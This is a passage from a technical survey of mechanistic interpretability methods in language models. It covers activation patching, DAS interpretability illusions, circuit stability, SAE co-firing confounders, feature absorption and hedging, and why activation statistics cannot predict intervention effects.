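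Such departures may do no harm. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v of that input satisfies Wv = 0, then v doesn't change the layer's output. But departures can do harm when they activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being tested, because a departure that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

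Zhang and Nanda found that the type of corruption can change which units look important. They corrupted prompts either by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones. In their first experiment, they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak with swapped words, which was hardly noticeable.

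Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They compared their results with a circuit of attention heads that earlier researchers had identified for this task, and flagged a head if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Measured by probability, swapping words found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Adding noise found two of the four steering heads and one of the two detection heads. Neither method found more than one of the three heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence.

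The noise experiment also classed a head in the first layer as harmful, although the earlier work had shown that it helps by detecting the repeated name. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda offer this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism they meant to measure. They recommend swapping words, but they don't dismiss all results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks with another model, noise gave less concentrated results than swapping words did.

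### The prompt pair

Patching can only find units whose activations differ between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds units that respond to the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds units that respond to the language. Units that prepare the model to name a place have nearly the same activations on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching them has little effect, even if the model could not answer without them.

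If zeroing a unit stops the model from outputting "Rome", the unit may be involved in geography, English grammar or something else the prompt requires. Patching's main advantage over ablation is that a well-chosen pair of prompts holds most of these constant.

A pair of prompts can easily differ in more ways than the researcher intended, though. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing only the last "John" to "Mary" makes the answer John, but it also moves the answer from second place to first. Swapping the names throughout makes the answer John and keeps it in second place. Patching will therefore detect a unit that carries only the information "the answer is the second name" when the first corrupted prompt is used, but not when the second is.

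Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several corrupted prompts, with narrow differences when searching for a circuit and a wide variety when confirming it. To confirm a circuit, they recommend noising everything *outside* it and checking that the behaviour survives. A circuit that passes this test is sufficient on those prompts, but a smaller one might also pass.

### Patching a direction instead of a unit

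Information in a network often lies along a direction spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore sometimes patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and h_A and h_B are a layer's activations on prompts A and B, then patching from A into B gives

patched activation = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it makes the model give the intended answer.

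*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a patch can succeed even though the model doesn't use v, which the paper calls an interpretability illusion. In the simplest case, a layer has two relevant directions. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the output, but ordinary inputs never activate it. Suppose prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching the whole activation from A into B gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change it either. But if v points halfway between the two directions, the formula gives (0, 1). The difference along the first direction, which normally has no effect, has now activated the second, which can change the output.

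Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass along the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the answer. They trained DAS to find a direction for this information among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% it tends to reverse the preference.

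| Patch | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction, minus the part that later computation can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction behaves as a genuine one should. Removing its unread part barely changes the effect of patching, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the unread part eliminates most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the original preference. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

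They expect the illusion to be common wherever an uninvolved MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the information there. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Other directions can write almost anything to it. Training a direction to patch can combine the two kinds. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL when patching one fact over another, using 40 pairs of facts.

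Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute this account. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that the definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already said that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

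A direction that reliably changes the output is useful to someone who only wants to control that output, regardless of how it works. But this doesn't show that the layer 8 MLP handles name positions, and the whole-activation result is strong evidence against that claim.

How often this happens is harder to determine, because nobody knows the true mechanism in most models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful intervention still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "he" and "she", and between "is" and "are".

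On the pronoun task, when DAS could train on models altered to include pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on those planted pathways. Two standard measures of distance from natural activations failed to identify the successes on this task that relied on a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The activations from these successes tended to be *closer* to natural ones than the activations from genuine successes.

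Liu and Chen's own test restricts neurons further downstream to the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the same scale when individual neurons had left their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in some of these cases, but not reliably.

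The planted pathways show that optimised interventions will use a shortcut if there is one, but not that unaltered models contain many. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, about 30% of successes on the "is"/"are" task depended on such neurons, but only under a version of DAS barred from using the genuine direction. The low rates are reassuring about ordinary patching, though the test could have missed the kinds of pathways it was poor at detecting in the altered models.

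### Would another researcher find the same circuit?

Patching scores a unit or connection on one prompt pair. To get a circuit for a whole behaviour, researchers average each unit's or connection's scores over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux and colleagues studied how much the resulting circuit varies with the data and settings.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates the score from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But the circuit depends on a cut-off, and the remaining noise can still move connections close to it in or out.

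Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. At that value, two circuits with 20 connections each share about 14. Generating fresh prompts of the same type gave 0.79, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

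Changing the settings had a larger effect. Seven versions of EAP produced seven circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task in which the model must complete a date range with a year later than the one given. Six of these circuits were equally good by one measure, disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Overlap also fell as low as 0.07 on the IOI task, but that result is less informative because those circuits were poor accounts of the behaviour. They had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, and the researchers acknowledge that the circuits could share a stable core of connections while the peripheral ones change.

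Better data may not lead to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

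Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a harmless connection, since adding one to a working circuit counts as another circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would settle the matter, because one explanation could then lose to a completely different one over a single extra node. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, up to about four gates. The

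 second finding gives some reason to hope that a language model, which does many things with the same weights, is less ambiguous than a toy network. But nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to demonstrate it. They also note that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the model.

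A circuit can be stable and still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons.

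The task's circuit covered 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit when built from heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when built from neurons, so the neuron circuits vary much more from prompt to prompt. The researchers then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Zeroing a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's, which suggests that these circuits are not specific to their task. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The conclusions held when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of zeros. In one model, SAE latents behaved much like neurons.

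TheSEARCH method affected the circuit even more than the task did. The researchers repeated the search with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

Some of the overlap between tasks may be real. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These may do something every task needs, such as turning tokens into a usable form. Zeroing them would then damage any task, so even if zeroing a circuit reduces accuracy much more than zeroing random components, that is weak evidence that the circuit explains that task in particular.

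## Can units fire together without influencing each other, and the reverse?

Units A and B from the earlier example each fire on 110 of 1,000 inputs, and they fire together on 100. Suppose both are neurons in the same MLP block and both respond to the word "violin", which appears in exactly those 100 inputs. Each also fires on 10 inputs where the other doesn't. The neurons in a block all compute at once from the same input, so neither A nor B receives the other's output at that token.

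The rule A → B has a confidence of 0.91, and B fires on only 10 of the 890 inputs where A does not fire. As in the "Paris" example, the shared word explains this association. If a researcher sets A to zero on all 1,000 inputs, B still fires on the same 110.

### Sources of co-firing between unconnected units

The simplest reason units fire together without influencing each other is that they respond to the same content in the input, such as the word "violin". This can happen with any latents of one SAE, because the autoencoder computes them all in parallel from the same activations. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared pairs of latents that were active in the same layer, on the same prompt and at the same token. One latent in each pair had a direction that favours a coherent group of output tokens, such as "frozen", "ice" and "cold". The other had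 a vector of matching size but no such group. Zeroing the first latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while zeroing the second changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The comparison favours the first latent because the researchers chose the token to suit it, and the second may have affected something else. Still, two latents that are active at the same moment can have very different effects on the output.

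Token position can also make units fire together. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 62 latents in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B that fire almost exclusively at this marker. Suppose two latents fire at the first token of every text and nowhere else. If every text is 100 tokens long and each token counts as a transaction, the pair has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 100. The lift is 1 if each text counts as a transaction, because both latents are then on in every transaction.

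These latents respond to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. Early MLP blocks write them, and later attention heads tend to attend to the tokens that carry them. Massive activations are therefore an example of another confounder, a common upstream unit. Delisle and Tan removed the signal's main direction from the output of the second of 32 MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction from the same block left it at 2.6. The model clearly depends on what this block writes. The block probably drives the 62 latents too, but the experiment did not test whether they stopped firing.

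Units in different layers can fire together without influencing each other, because the residual stream keeps what an early block adds. Suppose layer 3 writes a signal that a unit in layer 5 and a unit in layer 9 both read. The two units fire on the same tokens, but switching off the layer 5 unit leaves the signal in the stream, so the layer 9 unit fires as before. Their order still suggests that the first influences the second, and a chain of rules between layers, like those ExplaiNN builds, would look the same whether or not it did.

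Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest how long such a signal can last. In each layer of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, they found the direction along which activations vary most, the first principal component. In six consecutive layers, it accounted for between 87% and 93% of the variation. They computed the direction separately for each layer, so the figures are consistent with a single persisting signal but don't prove that there is only one.

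Pooling different kinds of input can create an association that exists in none of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are computer code. Two units each fire on 50 of the code texts and fire together on 25, the number expected by chance. On the other 900 texts, each unit fires on 30 and they fire together on 1, again the number expected by chance. In the pooled data, each unit fires on 80 texts and both fire on 26, compared with the 6.4 expected by chance. The lift is 26/6.4, or about 4.1, although it is exactly 1 within each kind of text.

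The first token of a text can act as a different kind of input in this sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in activations across all tokens, but when Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the strongest direction accounted for only 3%. Leaving out first tokens is therefore an easy precaution for that model, but it is not enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stayed at 99.7% because other tokens also have massive activations.

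### One large signal and many latents

A massive activation can make a whole group of latents fire together. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that allow 64 active latents per token. They counted a latent as aligned with the dominant direction if the squared cosine between the two was at least 0.01, a low threshold but well above what random directions usually reach. On tokens with massive activations, which were 1% to 3% of all tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents were aligned. On ordinary tokens, about 3 were aligned in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

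Delisle and Tan counted active latents per token, not joint firings per pair, but the aligned latents in GPT-2's SAE almost certainly fire together often. There were about 67 of them. If 63 are active on a typical token with massive activations, an average pair fires together on about 88% of such tokens. A search for co-firing latents would probably group them into a tight cluster.

It would be a mistake to look for a shared meaning in that cluster. Delisle and Tan prove that, if the signal is considered alone, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct it perfectly from different sets of latents. Suppose the signal has strength a along a direction v, and u is any direction at right angles to v. Two latents can represent it as

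a × (0.5v + 0.87u) + a × (0.5v − 0.87u) = a × v

The parts along u cancel. The two latents have the same activation on every input, so their correlation is 1, even though neither feeds into the other. The direction u is arbitrary and may be unrelated to the signal.

Zeroing one of these latents is also misleading. It removes half the signal but leaves an uncancelled 0.87a along u that was not in the stream before. Zeroing both removes the signal without adding anything along u. This seems to happen in practice. For each of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part at right angles to the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent.

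The latents in the cluster depend largely on the random start of training. When the researchers retrained the GPT-2 SAE from a different start, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match in the new SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. So co-firing and single ablations could pick out the same latents, and a researcher who took that agreement as confirmation would be wrong about what the latents represent.

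In three models, patching these latents also failed to change a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five from each model's top 50 and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The patch never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded aligned latents from the ranking, the success rate rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation, the success rate was about 65% whether or not aligned latents were excluded.

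The exclusion removes at most 4% of the latents in use, and a researcher can apply it before searching for co-firing groups. The problem may also be smaller in many published SAEs. Large activations inflate the usual score for how well an SAE reconstructs its input. Delisle and Tan found little of this inflation in the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, some of which rescale activations or leave out special tokens.

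### Conditioning on other units

As in the earlier Ising example, the standard remedy for a confounder is to compare A and B only among inputs where the confounder has the same value. This also works for "violin" if the researcher has recorded whether the word is present. Both units fire on all 100 inputs with the word, and they never fire together on the other 900.

She can't make this comparison without a record of the word or of a unit that tracks it, and an incomplete record only partly helps. Suppose a unit C responds to "violin" on 80 of the 100 inputs and misses the other 20. Among the 920 inputs where C is silent, A and B each fire on 30 and fire together on 20. Their correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.66, but their lift rises from 8.3 to 20 because both units fire much less often on these inputs. A researcher who relies on lift might conclude that she has ruled out the confounder and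 found a stronger link.

Conditioning can also hide a real influence. If A drives C and C drives B, A's state gives no further information about B once C's state is known. The same is true if C drives both A and B, so the counts in the Ising example fit both cases equally well.

Looking only at inputs where a later unit fires can create an association between unrelated units. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on 100 of 1,000 inputs, so they fire together on 10. A later unit C fires whenever at least one of them does, which is on 190 inputs. Among those 190, B fires on 10 of the 100 inputs where A is on, and on all 90 where A is off, because C fires without A only when B is on. The lift between A and B is 1 over the full data but 0.19 when C is on, so the two units appear negatively associated.

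Recording activations only on inputs where the network shows a certain behaviour can cause the same distortion, even without a statistical model, because it selects on a common effect of the units that produce the behaviour.

A pairwise Ising fit conditions every unit on all the others, whatever their layers, so for any pair A and B it includes their common causes, the units between them and their common effects. The order of computation helps to tell these apart. A unit that runs after both A and B cannot have caused either one's activation at that token, so the researcher can leave it out. A unit that runs before both is a possible confounder and is usually worth including. Whether to include a unit between A and B depends on whether the researcher wants to measure A's total influence on B or only its direct influence.

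### How SAE training builds co-occurrence into the units

Controlling for a concept requires a unit that fires whenever the concept is present. SAE training discourages this when features occur together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

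This happens because an SAE is penalized for using many latents or large activations. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a separate latent for each feature would have to activate both on that word. If each latent's direction has length 1 and both features have strength 1, the two activations add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the features can represent both with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce its penalty without losing accuracy by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general "starts with S" latent off for that word. The researchers named this feature absorption.

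The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which one feature was present on 25% of inputs and three others on 5% each. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent per feature. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. After this change, the common feature's latent did not activate on inputs that contained that rarer feature.

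This reverses the co-firing statistics. In the artificial data, the common feature is present whenever the rarer one is, so the rule from the rarer feature to the common one has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 4. The two latents never fire together, so their lift is 0. A researcher who mined the latents would see two mutually exclusive units, even though the data contain a parent concept and its special case.

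Interventions on Gemma-2-2B confirmed that the "short" latent carried the first-letter information. The researchers prompted the model to name a word's first letter and compared the correct letter's logit with the average logit of the other letters. For the word "short", zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

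Co-activation statistics can also mislead when an SAE splits or fuses features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, such as one for tokens starting with a capital L and another for a lower-case l. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the narrow latents as covering the broad one's inputs with almost no overlap, so a search for co-firing latents would not group them. The same paper defines a family of latents as a group that tends to activate together, but its formal condition requires only that some inputs activate all of them, not that they influence each other. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of fusion, in which an SAE has one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", so the co-occurrence no longer appears between units.

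An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. In one of their examples, feature f is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with a second feature, g, on 10%. If the SAE's only latent represents f alone, it misses g on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Pointing the latent slightly towards g adds a small error on inputs with f alone but reduces the error on inputs with both. The best direction is about 0.96f + 0.29g, which lowers the average error to 0.07.

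The mixture also affects interventions. On an input with f alone, this latent adds about 0.92f + 0.28g to the reconstruction. If a researcher zeroes the latent and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, she also subtracts about 0.28g, even though g was not present. Any later unit that reads g may respond, and she would attribute that response to f, although it results from a correlation in the training data.

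Chanin and his co-authors found that when two features tended to exclude each other, the single latent took on a negative component of the feature that had no latent. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly when they were merely correlated, so width helps with hedging. But absorption, which affects features where one always implies the other, gets worse as SAEs get wider. To test for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued the training, and checked whether the old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The shift was largest in narrow SAEs but still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

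### Influence without co-firing

If a unit is always on, its firing has no statistical relationship with the firing of any other unit. Its support is 1, so any rule between it and another unit has a lift of 1. If its activation also never changes, it has no variance and its correlations are undefined. The unit can still strongly influence other units. Suppose A always has the value 5, and a later unit B outputs max(0, s + A − 6), where s is a signal that varies with the input. B fires whenever s is above 1, but if A is set to zero, B fires only when s is above 6.

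Some interventions also miss a unit whose activation never changes. If A is always 5, replacing it with its mean has no effect. To detect A's influence, the researcher has to set it to zero or another value it never takes, which brings the risks of using unnatural values.

Massive activations come close to being a real example of influence without correlation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan replaced the strength of the dominant direction at every token with its average over all tokens, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each token's position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60. The loss depends on the signal being strong at the first token, but hardly on how its exact strength varies between texts. Recordings of first tokens alone would therefore contain little useful variation for measuring correlations. The results for GPT-2 were similar. In Qwen-2.5-7B,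 even the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so in that model the variation matters too.

A signal that is present on every input may not appear among an SAE's latents, because the SAE could put it entirely into the bias, the fixed vector it adds to every reconstruction. In the hedging experiments with two independent features and one latent, the bias included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to the share of inputs on which that feature was present. Neither a co-firing search nor an ablation of latents would find a signal that is entirely in the bias.

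If A suppresses B, it influences B but makes the two fire together less often. A search for sets of units that frequently fire together would miss this pair, as it would miss the latents for Monday and Tuesday. A researcher could look for pairs that fire together less often than chance predicts (a lift below 1), but she needs enough data. A co-firing count of zero would stand out for units as common as A and B, but SAE latents fire so much more rarely that almost every unrelated pair can have a count of zero too.

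Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found suppression of this kind in the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs on the heads' outputs and used the model's weights to work out which pairs of earlier features make an output latent fire. One output latent fires when "com" follows "://", which usually means the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears in the text, the latent's activation falls. The researchers call this an absence rule because the latent's firing depends on a word not being there.

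An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, in proportion to how strongly each one attracts it. Suppose "://" attracts attention with strength 4 and all the other tokens together with strength 1, so "://" gets 4/5 of the weight. If its content pushes the output latent up by 1 per unit of weight, the total push is 0.8. Now add "twitter", with strength 15 and content that pushes the latent down by 0.2 per unit of weight. "://" then gets 4/20 of the weight and "twitter" gets 15/20, so the total push is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. Most of the fall (0.6 of 0.75) comes from the attention that "twitter" takes away from "://".

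To find candidates, the researchers looked for a distractor, a feature that attracts more attention than the one that triggers the latent and lowers the latent's activation. Depending on the layer, between 5% and 25% of the inputs that matched a latent's trigger pattern also contained its distractor. The latent's activation was lower on those inputs, but this is only an association. For the first layer, they also inserted the distractor word at the start of texts that contained the pattern. The average activation fell, and it fell further with more copies. The weights predict this effect, but a comparison with unrelated words would make the result more convincing, because any inserted word gives the head another token to attend to.

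It is less certain how common absence rules are. The paper's figures for the share of features with a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. The rules are easy to miss because someone who studies a latent by collecting texts on which it fires will see very few examples of what stops it from firing.

An influence can also cancel out of every pairwise statistic. Suppose a later unit C computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of A and B, and all four combinations of A and B are equally common:

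| A | B | C | C with A forced off |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | on |
| on | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | on |

C fires on half the inputs where A is on and half of those where A is off. The same is true of B and C, and of A and B. Every pair has a lift of 1 and a correlation of zero, and all three couplings in a pairwise Ising model would be zero. Yet changing A changes C on every input.

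Averaging the results of an intervention hides this too, because forcing A off turns C off in the third row and on in the fourth.

A rule search could find the relationship if it also counted "off" states as items. The rule "A on and B off → C on" has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2. But the search would have to cover triples instead of pairs, with twice as many items.

The cancellation is exact only because A and B are each on half the time, and SAE latents usually fire far less often. If A and B fire independently on 10% of inputs each, C fires on 90% of the inputs where A is on and on 10% of those where A is off. The rule A → C then has a lift of 5. A co-firing map would include that link but would not show that A turns C off whenever B is on.

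## Can activation data alone predict what an intervention will do?

Co-firing statistics can miss an influence or suggest one that doesn't exist. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs can predict what an intervention would do, so a better statistic would not remove the problem.

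Researchers usually find SAE latents by observation and then use them for interventions. They rank the latents by how closely each one's activation tracks a behaviour. They then ablate the top-ranked latents, or steer with them by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream.

For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, an observational method that scores the importance of latents while allowing for correlations between them, selected 39 latents for this kind of prompt. Zeroing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, despite changing the residual stream only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their overall results, using a rule that only allowed cases where a gradient-based selection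 had outperformed FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### The probe-implied change and the first-order effect

H is the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the first, and F(H) is the output being studied, here the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to H. Steering adds the same edit on every prompt, while the edit in ablation depends on the prompt because it removes whatever the latent contributed there.

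A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity from activations. Guo and colleagues used one that predicts the output from a latent's score, which measures how far the residual stream at the last token points along the latent's direction. Its slope, β, is the covariance of the score and the output divided by the variance of the score. If the slope were a causal effect, an edit would change the output by

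ρ(Δ) = β × average change in the score

This is the probe-implied change. The second quantity is the edit's first-order effect, which the paper calls the intervention attribution:

α(Δ) = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Here ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output with respect to H, so α is the attribution patching estimate for the edit, averaged over prompts. Recorded activations and outputs are enough to compute ρ, but α also requires gradients from the model.

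### Functions that agree on every recorded activation

Suppose two units always have the same activation, so that H = (X, X), and the output equals the second unit's activation. A probe that reads only the first unit has a slope of 1, because in the data the output rises by 1 whenever that unit rises by 1. If we add 1 to the first unit and leave the second alone, the probe's prediction rises by 1, but the output doesn't change.

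More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Consider a whole family of possible outputs, one for each number t:

output = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

On every natural activation the two units are equal, so the term with t is zero and the output is X. All these functions therefore produce the same data. But adding 1 to only the first unit changes the output by t, which could be 0, 1, 50 or −50. In the data, one unit never changes without the other, so the data contain no information about the effect of changing only one.

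The general proof is similar. If the average edit isn't a linear combination of differences between natural activations, part of it points in a direction, v, in which the data never vary. Adding any multiple of movement along v to the output function leaves every recorded output unchanged but shifts the effect of the edit. The choice of multiple can give the effect any size and either sign. Assuming that the output function is smooth doesn't rule this out, because the added term is linear and adds no curvature.

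This applies to correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and the coefficients of any probe. It also applies to the co-firing statistics described earlier (support, lift and Ising couplings), which depend only on recorded activations and so are the same for every value of t.

The proof assumes that the researcher knows nothing else about the output function. Someone with access to the network can find t directly by computing the gradient or running the edit.

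### Where the gap comes from

Guo and colleagues also show that the gap between the two quantities splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance of edit and gradient

The paper's name for the curvature term is the Stein residual. Each of the paper's small examples isolates one term. The last column gives the change that the full edit would make.

| Source of the gap | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe implies | First-order effect | Actual average change |
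|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the curvature example, the recorded outputs are −1 and 1, and a straight line between them has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. A probe measures how the output differs between prompts, which can be a poor guide to how the output responds to a small change on any one prompt.

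The omitted-variable term arises because a probe attributes to a unit the effects of everything that varies with it, for instance through a shared cause. In a language model, the omitted variable may be the same latent at another token. Suppose a latent fires on the country's name but never on the last token of the prompt. A probe that reads only the last token predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect, because the latent is already inactive there, however large the real effect is.

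The covariance term matters for ablation because ablation makes a large edit where a latent is strongly active and none where it is inactive. In the example, the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. But ablation changes x only on the prompts where x is 2 and the slope is 1, so the average of the products is −1. Across the latents that FDFI selected in four models, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 17% to 52% of cases.

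The last row also shows that the first-order effect isn't always the better prediction. Setting x to zero changes the output by −0.5 on average, the same change the probe implied. The edit moves the active prompts to an activation that also occurs naturally, so the effect can be predicted from the existing data.

### How large is the gap in language models?

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included capitals, birthplaces, antonyms, IOI and simple arithmetic. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

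The analysis compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens, which avoids associations created by pooling different kinds of input. When a probe was fitted to a whole task instead, differences between these groups typically accounted for 63% to 82% of its coefficient.

For the latents that FDFI selected, the median first-order effect of steering was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficient could make this ratio small even if the two quantities were equal, so the researchers simulated that case. Noise alone would have given median ratios of about 7% to 23%, and all 20,000 simulated medians for each model were higher than the observed one.

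The evidence about signs is less clear. The coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the latents, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Both quantities were clearly different from zero in 141 cases, and they had opposite signs in 27 of those.

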